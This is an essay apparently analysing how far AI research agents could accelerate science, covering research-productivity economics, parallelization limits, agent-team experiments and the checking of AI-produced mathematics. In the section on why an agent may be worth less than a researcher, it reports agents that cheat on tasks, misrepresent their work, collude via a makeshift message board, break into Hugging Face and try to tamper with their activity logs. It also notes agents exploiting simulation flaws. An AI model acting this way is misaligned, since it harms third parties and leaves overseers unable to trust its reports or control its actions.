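High costs might not last long either. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a 58-fold cost difference would disappear in about a year and a half. But the price of a given level can only start falling once some system has reached it, so the first expert-level systems could be scarce for a year or two before they became plentiful. The supply of computing is growing as well. Li's *AI inference capacity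 grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips can support, and the growth in its title suggests that token counts from 2025 are now too low.

### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

The owners of a large computer can often choose between running many copies of an AI and running fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If speed and number traded off evenly, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed. Both options would produce the same amount of thinking per day, but they would not be equally useful for every problem.

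A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person's lives through a year in less than nine hours. If a mathematical proof would take one person ten years, and each step depends on the one before, this mind could finish it in under four days. A thousand mathematicians at ordinary speed might not finish much sooner than one would. The fast mind also avoids the time a team loses to briefing colleagues and accidentally repeating each other's work.

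But everything outside the fast mind seems a thousand times slower to it:

- An ordinary 3-gigahertz processor seems to run at 3 megahertz, about as fast as a home computer from around 1980.
- A program that runs for ten minutes seems to take a week.
- A three-day cell experiment seems to take eight years.
- A three-month training run for a large AI model seems to take 250 years, and Chan and colleagues note that such runs can take even longer than three months.

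Faster computers would help with some of this, and a good enough simulation could replace some experiments. But Genewein and colleagues note that experiments nobody can simulate precisely enough have to happen in real time. The fast mind could start a thousand experiments and move between them while it waits, but it would need the same equipment as a thousand ordinary researchers. Extra speed helps most with long chains of reasoning, while extra copies help when there are many separate things to try and enough equipment to try them.

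### Why an agent may be worth less than a researcher

Today's agents make mistakes that a laboratory wouldn't accept from an experienced employee. Chan and colleagues write that agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and can't complete some tasks at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Small errors also accumulate over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

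AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on early evidence from two case studies. Many other evaluations have found that agents can make progress on AI research, but those evaluations covered only narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

If a person needs one hour to check a day's work by one researcher-equivalent, 22,000 researcher-equivalents need 2,750 full-time checkers. Twenty million would need 2.5 million checkers, more than a quarter of all the researchers UNESCO counted. Supervisors also have to watch what the agents do while they work. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

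Agents could check each other's work, which would save people time. But copies of one model have the same training, so they may miss the same flaws. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1 percent chance of spotting a flaw in an experiment, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If the copies' shared training leaves them all unable to spot the flaw, the chance is zero however many of them check.

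Partly shared errors also do a lot of damage. When someone averages the judgments of *n* equally reliable judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the result is as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 5,000 copies, the answer is about 10 if the correlation is 0.1, and still only about 98 if it is 0.01. These correlations are illustrative, not measured in real AI models, and human experts who read the same textbooks share blind spots too.

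Shared errors matter most when copies choose what to try or review each other's results, and less when 5,000 copies each carry out a different, well-planned experiment. A laboratory could make its copies less alike by training them as specialists, giving them different information or using models from several companies. But pooling what the copies learn, one of the benefits of copying, makes them more alike.

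## Does research speed up in proportion to the number of researchers?

If a field with 300 researchers gained the 22,000 researcher-equivalents that 5,000 brain-scale machines might supply, it would have about 74 times as many researchers. It probably wouldn't progress 74 times as fast, because some of the new researchers would repeat each other's work and the field would use up its easiest discoveries sooner. Economists describe both effects with one equation.

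### The research equation

The economist Charles I. Jones published the standard model in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI research. In its usual form, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology. In AI research, it might be the efficiency of training methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* rose 700-fold.
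- d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment.
- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers working at the same time.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by one percent, which economists call an elasticity. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to do that. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other so much that doubling their number more than doubles progress.
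- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the percentage shrinks as technology improves.

In the example, the field goes from 300 researchers to 22,300, about 74 times as many. Progress starts out 74 times faster if λ is 1, but only 8.6 times faster (the square root of 74) if λ is 0.5.

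The main reason to expect λ to be below 1 is that researchers may duplicate each other's work. A company that doubles its workers, factories and materials can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. Anyone can reuse an idea without using it up, so a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

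Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas to test this year, and each researcher picks one at random. The original 300 researchers would test about 259 different ideas. With 22,300 researchers, the field would test practically all 1,000, which is less than four times as many. Better planning would prevent some of the overlap, but 21,300 researchers would still have no new idea to test.

### How the gain wears down

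If β is above zero, progress slows from its initial rate as technology improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage rate of progress, which is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup> and so falls as *A* grows.

The table shows what would happen to a field that had been improving by 5 percent a year before the machines arrived, if λ were 0.5 and the workforce stayed at 22,300.

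| β | Yearly rate at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Level of technology after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 10 times the starting level |
| 1 | 43% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 5.3 times |
| 3 | 43% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 2.4 times |

The field returns to improving by 5 percent a year after about 18 years if β is 1, and after six years if β is 3.

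The original 300 researchers would have slowed down too, so these falling rates make the machines look less useful than they are. As long as neither workforce changes in size, the larger one reaches any given level of technology 8.6 times as fast, whatever β is, so the 300 would have needed 86 years to reach the level it reaches in ten. If β is high, the years saved would have brought less improvement.

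### Chips, crops and cancer

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in several industries, products and firms. They divided each technology's yearly growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They usually estimated that number by dividing research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wage of a highly educated worker.

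The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took, on average, about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

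American farmers' yields of major crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, with no lasting increase in the rate of growth. But the effort to improve corn and soybean seeds rose more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of published studies. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but about one year by 2006. Productivity in cancer research had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Life saved per trial is a crude measure of productivity, because trials differ greatly in size and people can live longer for reasons unrelated to new research.

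For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1. Each doubling of productivity then takes between eight and nine times as much research effort as the last. A field with the same β and 74 times its original workforce could make its technology about four times better before progress slowed to its original rate.

Data of this kind show only the ratio of β to λ. If 18 times as many researchers achieve the same yearly growth, ideas may have become harder to find, or researchers may be duplicating each other's work. Machine researchers could recover some of the loss from duplication by coordinating better, but if ideas are harder to find, each one takes more work no matter who does it.

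Another dispute is whether to measure progress in percentages at all. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. A doubling of chip density today adds about two million times as many components as one in the early 1970s did. Although there are now 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 100,000 times as many components as before. Both descriptions can be true under the research equation. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips if λ is 1, a fixed number of researchers makes absolute gains that keep growing while the percentage gains shrink.

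### Could machine researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder?

The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold in about four decades, or about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the field of 300 people would take 64 years to reach 22,300. The number of machine researchers could grow far faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

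Genewein and colleagues also estimate that "effective compute", the amount of computing available adjusted for better software, is growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from more efficient software, which gives about 11, and round down to 10. At that rate, the number of machine researchers could grow 18-fold in about 15 months. Without the higher spending, the yearly gain is about 4.5-fold, and growing 18-fold would take almost two years.

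They call tenfold growth conservative and cite the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), whose estimates for the separate gains imply a higher rate. At a higher rate, machine research effort would outgrow the rising difficulty of finding new ideas even more easily. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a related case for AI research, where machine researchers could improve their own software and so increase their own numbers.

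Genewein and colleagues conclude that research getting harder may slow progress only a little, at least for the thinking rather than the experiments. I think their comparison with chips shows that past growth in the number of human researchers is a poor guide to how quickly machine research effort could grow, but not that a field could use the extra effort as quickly as it arrived.

The equation may describe the past well but fail when research effort grows very fast. If effort rises tenfold every year, the equation implies that technology eventually rises by a factor of 10<sup>λ/β</sup> a year. With the ratio that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, productivity would double every year. With the ratio for chips, density would rise more than 100,000-fold every year. Chipmakers need months just to make one batch of chips, so they couldn't design, test and improve enough generations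 to do that.

### A limit on working in parallel

The equation sets no limit on how fast progress can go. If λ is even slightly above zero, enough researchers can produce any speed. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that assuming no limit is implausible.

His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, even a larger team has to wait between rounds.

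Trammell argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can be useful. He doesn't claim that physics limits progress to any particular rate. Engineers with better tools, including better robots, might one day rebuild the same factory very quickly.

He calls the missing ingredient "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time, and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents. In his account, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If the field in our example could use only 3,000 researchers at once, the other 19,300 would add nothing. Progress would start out 10 times faster if λ is 1, and about 3 times faster if λ is 0.5.

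Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. That could change once machines do the research, because their numbers could grow so quickly. He considers a situation where AI systems do all AI research, and better software lets the same computers run more of them. There are three possibilities:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit then makes no difference, and the predictions of the standard models still hold.
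2. Parallelization technology improves faster than AI technology as a whole, but more slowly than research effort grows. Progress still becomes explosive, but it takes longer.
3. Parallelization technology improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

If Trammell is right that earlier fields rarely came close to the limit, past growth rates can't show which of these will happen. His argument also doesn't establish how high the limit is. The robot factory example shows convincingly that some limit exists, but ten minutes is an extreme case. A field that expanded 74-fold and had several years to adjust might stay well below the limit.

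### Why experiments have to wait

Trammell shows that AI researchers can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, however many chips they have. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could be only 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible versions. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

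Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they often need the results of one before they can choose the next. Training a model also involves long chains of calculations in which each step uses the previous step's result. Trammell calls this "serial depth". More chips let a laboratory run more chains side by side, but finishing a single chain sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

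Even a small amount of work that must be done in order can greatly limit how much extra researchers speed up a project. Suppose a tenth of the work must be done in order and researchers can divide the rest perfectly. With 74 times as many researchers, the project would go about nine times faster, and with a million times as many, only about ten times faster.

### Why machines may coordinate better than people

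The researchers' thinking also needs coordination. A million machine researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread themselves across the promising directions, and fit their work together. Trammell gives several reasons why they may do this better than people:

- New copies don't need years of education or time to settle in.
- They can share code, experiment records and other results in forms that machines read directly.
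- They presumably won't be tempted to leave a laboratory and start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes are.

Genewein and colleagues add that machines can exchange far more information than people can. Human companies need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to every employee. An AI chief executive might be able to, which would remove some bureaucratic delays.

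Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with machines could bring a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. A workforce that kept growing fast enough would still eventually reach the new limit.

Copies share blind spots, which is a serious disadvantage for now. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks companies will eventually be able to train AI teams with more varied thinking than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. If he is right, λ could rise over time, though we don't yet have direct evidence that it will.

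### What happens when experimenters add agents

Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be split up, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They could then see at what group size extra agents start mostly repeating work or getting in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The difficulty is separating the effect of crowding (λ in the research equation) from the effect of ideas getting harder to find as the work advances (β).

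An experiment published two months before his essay comes close to this. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to improve the training of nanochat, another small language model, using five-minute training runs on a single H100 chip. The agents formed three teams that worked simultaneously on the model's structure, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its parameters. They found seven improvements across these areas, which suggests that the problem divides into parts fairly well. But the experiment compared the teams with a single agent, so it doesn't show how many agents would be too many.

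*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how well a group of AI research agents performs. It predicts a score from 0 to 100 based on the number of agents, *N*, and the time they have, *t*:

score = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *a* × log(*bN* + 1) × log(*ct* + 1)

The researchers fit the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to their results. Once there are many agents, each doubling of their number adds about the same amount to *g*, and each equal increase in *g* raises the score by less than the last. The formula could help a laboratory decide whether to run more agents or run them for longer. It is less useful as evidence that returns diminish, because the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it.

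Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested groups of up to about 100 agents on 12 difficult tasks, including writing fast programs for graphics chips and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Each agent ran for 12 hours on a fairly small language model. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

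When agents worked separately, the benefit of adding more soon shrank. The first 20 agents achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the total improvement that about 100 agents achieved. Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical approximation. If attempts have an average score of μ and typically differ from it by σ, the best of *N* separate attempts scores about

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. By this formula, going from 300 separate attempts to 22,300 raises the best score by only about one standard deviation. A field would gain very little from 22,000 extra researchers if they all worked on the same problem separately.

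Agents did better when they could share discoveries in an online forum. Ten teams of ten scored 27 percent higher on average than 100 separate agents. In the proof task with the largest gain, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best team scored 55. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent.

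Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work also lowered scores, so the easy communication that Genewein and colleagues expect of machines doesn't yet make them good managers. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), however, agents that specialised and shared their findings wrote programs for graphics chips that took 2 to 28 percent less time to run than those written by agents exploring independently. The way agents organise themselves can change how much a larger workforce helps, as Trammell's argument implies.

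In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research had groups of up to 1,024 agents rebuild large pieces of software from scratch in six hours. Without a central manager, the agents chose their own tasks, shared what they learned and checked each other's work. With 128 agents, the average share of tests that the rebuilt software passed rose from 19 to 29 percent across five programs.

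Only one of the programs, a document converter called pandoc, had a test with 1,024 agents. The results were:

| Agents | Share of pandoc tests passed after six hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 128 | 51% |
| 1,024 | 55% |

A thousand times as many agents passed only 1.6 times as many tests. This may overstate the effect of crowding, because the remaining tests were probably harder and no group could pass more than 100 percent.

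The time each group took to reach the same score is a better guide to λ, because every group then has to overcome the same amount of difficulty. On pandoc, Zhan and colleagues found that 8 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. The checks were too far apart for a precise estimate, and rebuilding a known program is easier to divide up than finding something new. If λ were also 0.4 in the field of 300 researchers, adding the 22,000 newcomers would initially make progress between five and six times faster.

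## What does research need besides thinking?

The agents that rebuilt pandoc needed only computers. A field that took on 22,000 machine researchers might also need laboratories, measurements, volunteers or permits, and if those stayed scarce, progress would speed up by less than the estimated five to six times. Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine the marginal return to labor or capital. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

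### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent researcher:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at their own pace, so developing a cancer cure may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- A shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but particle accelerators produce too little data to show which one is right.
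- Intrinsic complexity. When three stars orbit each other, a tiny error in measuring their positions soon ruins any forecast of where they will go. If the error grew tenfold every century, measuring the positions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three centuries.
- Constraints from people. Laws and fears can restrict a technology that works, and Amodei gives nuclear power as an example.
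- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Physical laws are absolute, but Amodei expects machine researchers to find ways around other limits. For example, they could build a bigger particle accelerator to supply the missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials.

In biology, he believes, thinking itself is often scarce. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He believes that many more talented researchers could make them ten or more times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many began as small projects that hardly anyone thought promising. Others came late. He says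 biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. A Japanese team noticed the strange repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005, researchers found that the pieces of DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and proposed that the sequences belonged to an immune system. They could make that comparison only because other laboratories had sequenced enough viruses by then. Another team confirmed the idea by experiment in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Better thinking might have shortened every stage, but part of the delay came from waiting for data.

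### How much can infinitely good machines speed up a field?

Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a mathematical model. (He is a different economist from the Charles I. Jones who published the research equation.) He treats research as a set of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The model depends on three quantities:

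- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do.
- *C* is how much work machines do per dollar on those tasks, compared with people.
- θ (theta) describes how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

If a project has two equally important tasks, both going at speed 1, and a machine makes one of them a billion times faster, the project's new speed depends on θ. When θ is 1, the project's speed is the ordinary average of the two task speeds, about 500 million. When θ is −1, it is their harmonic average, just under 2. As θ falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the speed of the slower task, which is still 1.

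Jones considers −1 a typical value. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. That study compared teams with different human members, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that in his own work, computers take a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

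For a field with a fixed budget and a θ of −1, Jones's equation implies the following speed-up over the same field with people doing everything:

1 / (1 − γ + γ/√*C*)<sup>2</sup>

As machines improve, *C* grows and γ/√*C* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up has a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>. If θ falls without limit, the ceiling drops to 1/(1 − γ).

| Share of tasks machines do | Speed-up if machines do 10 times as much per dollar (θ = −1) | Speed-up if they do 100 times as much (θ = −1) | Ceiling (θ = −1) | Ceiling as θ falls without limit |
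|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 9.6 times | 84 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

When machines do half the tasks almost for free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, so people get twice as much of that work done. If θ is −1, the abundant machine work also partly makes up for the scarce human work, which doubles progress again. If θ falls without limit, machine work can't make up for scarce human work, and only the first doubling remains.

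Computer scientists call the formula 1/(1 − γ) Amdahl's law. It gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only some of its parts speed up. The same limit is why the project that had to do a tenth of its work in strict order could speed up at most tenfold.

Moving money doesn't always help, though. A bigger budget can pay for more technicians, but it can't make cells grow faster. If machines remove half of the total time in a field and the rest is waiting, the field can go at most twice as fast, even if θ is −1. Jones connects Amdahl's law to a θ of −1 because the speed of a whole program is the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts.

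Jones's examples start from a field that already uses machines. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If all the equipment and materials this money buys became infinitely productive, and people kept their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of this non-staff work, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

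Handing people's tasks to machines raises the ceiling much more. If infinitely good machines took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, Jones's field would progress up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over nine tenths, it would progress up to 225 times as fast. These ceilings are higher than those in the table because the field's existing machines would become infinitely good too.

Jones also calculates that, with a θ of −1, speeding up progress tenfold, which is roughly what Amodei predicts for biology, would require machines to take over about half of the tasks that people do now. Below that share, no amount of intelligence is enough. In this model, a way around one of Amodei's limits would count as another task that machines can do. In the table, going from half the tasks to three quarters would raise the ceiling from 4 times to 16. Amodei and Jones therefore disagree less about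 the value of intelligence than about how soon machines could do most of a biologist's work, including the experiments.

### Which fields have the most to gain?

Jones expects enormous speed-ups to be possible in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are thinking. Experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development and particle physics, so even superintelligent machines might bring only modest gains there. He doesn't estimate γ for these fields but suggests doing so by dividing real research projects into small tasks and testing which ones machines can do reliably and more cheaply than people.

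In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics and 30 percent of what slows down commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, mathematics could then go 10 times faster and aviation about 1.4 times faster. AI can help design a better wing, but a company still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up production. Airlines then have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Duraisamy warns that these percentages could change if AI crosses some threshold of ability.

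When one field speeds up, growth in the whole economy speeds up by less, because the parts that improve slowly hold back the total. But small speed-ups add up over time. Jones considers an increase in yearly productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, which is about 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, living standards would be almost 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

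### Why mathematics and code moved first

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that as ideas become almost free, the cost of testing them becomes the main limit. AI programs can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming a prediction involves expensive calculations and then making the material in a laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be fastest in fields where a computer can check the results.

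Programmers can run new code against thousands of tests in minutes. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they express the original problem, but that takes much less work than checking every line of a long proof.

Easy checking also helps developers train AI models, because they can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. Duraisamy expects AI to take over the tasks where this feedback is clear and easy to get. He says that in his own field, turbulence, even the goal is unclear.

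Once a model is trained, a low success rate is tolerable if its results are easy to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published roughly one group of results for every eleven. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Ten failures for each success matter little when an attempt takes so little computing, but they would be far too many in a field where each attempt took a year of experiments.

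### How much of the new mathematics has anyone checked?

The most famous result came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a machine-written proof that it can. According to The Week's *Proof*, 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say the proof copied their unpublished work on the problem, which OpenAI denies.

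OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as a machine-checked version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But because the versions differ, the Lean check doesn't show whether the paper's proof, which mathematicians have been trying to follow, is correct.

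OpenAI has announced other results with less evidence that outsiders can examine. Three of them came on October 26:

- a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, for any number of dimensions
- a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems
- a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis

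This was the state of checking in early November 2026:

| Result | What OpenAI has released | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A paper and a Lean proof | Hansen's team found a mismatch, but he thinks the Lean proof is a solution |
| The 372 groups of results | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | Anyone can run the Lean proofs, but the other results need expert readers |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's output | Experts are starting to work through it |
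| Yang–Mills | No proof; OpenAI is withholding all 1,147 pages | Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced that it is correct |

Some mathematicians quickly praised the October manuscripts. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a person who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would instantly have won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He commented within about a day of the release, so his remark is better evidence of how important the result would be than of whether anyone had verified it.

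An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study has urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October, when it published estimates of the computing and the number of problems it had tried. The Yang–Mills announcement gave outsiders much less information.

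### Can researchers avoid expensive tests?

Outside mathematics and code, machine researchers would look for ways to do fewer physical experiments, such as studying data that others have already collected. Medical records might show that people who took a certain drug lived longer, but those people may have been healthier or richer to begin with. Tomašev and colleagues consider such data useful for narrowing down ideas, but researchers usually need an experiment to establish what causes what.

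Researchers can also simulate an experiment. Chemists already use simulations to study how drugs bind to proteins and whether new battery materials will be stable. But most simulations are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding flaws that let them score well without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as a filter before the real test.

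AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much AI can do with existing data. Finding one protein's shape could once take an entire PhD, and AlphaFold predicts one in seconds. But the program had to learn from shapes that laboratories had already measured. Duraisamy estimates that this data took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to produce, and few fields have a comparable collection.

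When tests are scarce, better thinking can still help researchers choose better ideas to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year, and one of them works. If machines suggest a million more compounds of the same quality, the laboratory still finds one a year. If machines choose so well that ten of the 100 work, it finds ten times as many with the same equipment. To find more than 100 a year, it would need more equipment or faster tests.

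The cost of testing can fall or rise over time. The price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, partly because of clinical trials. Tomašev and colleagues think laboratory robots will be needed to test machine-generated ideas on a large scale. That would require investment in buildings and equipment, which an AI company can't copy like software.

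### Could AI produce more papers without more progress?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists already produce far more papers without progressing faster, and that AI is likely to make this worse. They compare adding AI to widening a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. The rate of publication rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure, they write, suggests that progress held steady or slowed. About 90 percent of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 percent in 2015.

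Kapoor and Narayanan argue that scientists' attention is one bottleneck in research. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and when too many appear, they concentrate on those that everyone already cites, so papers with unfamiliar ideas get lost. Yet universities reward scientists for publishing more. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which researchers who adopted AI published 67 percent more papers and received three times as many citations, while their fields worked on a narrower range of topics. Some of the individual advantage may exist because ambitious researchers adopt new tools first.

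Errors are another problem. Narayanan and Kapoor collected more than 600 papers, across 30 fields, that were affected by machine-learning mistakes such as testing a model on data it had learned from. Another group reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found no clinically useful tools. Other scientists lose time when they build on results like these.

They worry most that accurate predictions might replace understanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict planetary motion very well, because they added another small circle to a planet's path whenever their predictions were off. More accurate predictions would never have led them to put the Sun at the center. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits learned to predict orbits well without learning the law of gravity.

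Even correct results can weaken a field if people don't understand them. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about structures called foliations that students stopped entering the field, although interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could do the same to other fields by solving their open problems without explaining the answers.

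This evidence is a strong reason not to measure progress by the number of papers, but it is weaker evidence that extra research slows science down. If ideas are getting harder to find, as the figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest, progress might have slowed much more without the extra researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains the whole slowdown, since new fields keep opening with easy questions of their own. They also acknowledge that measures of progress have flaws. By one measure, the AlphaFold paper isn't disruptive.

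A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while people such as Amodei are predicting the effects of very different future systems. Machine researchers that could read every paper would ease the shortage of attention and could check each one for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that already use AI to find mistakes in papers. But copies of one model would share blind spots, so they might all overlook the same unfamiliar idea.

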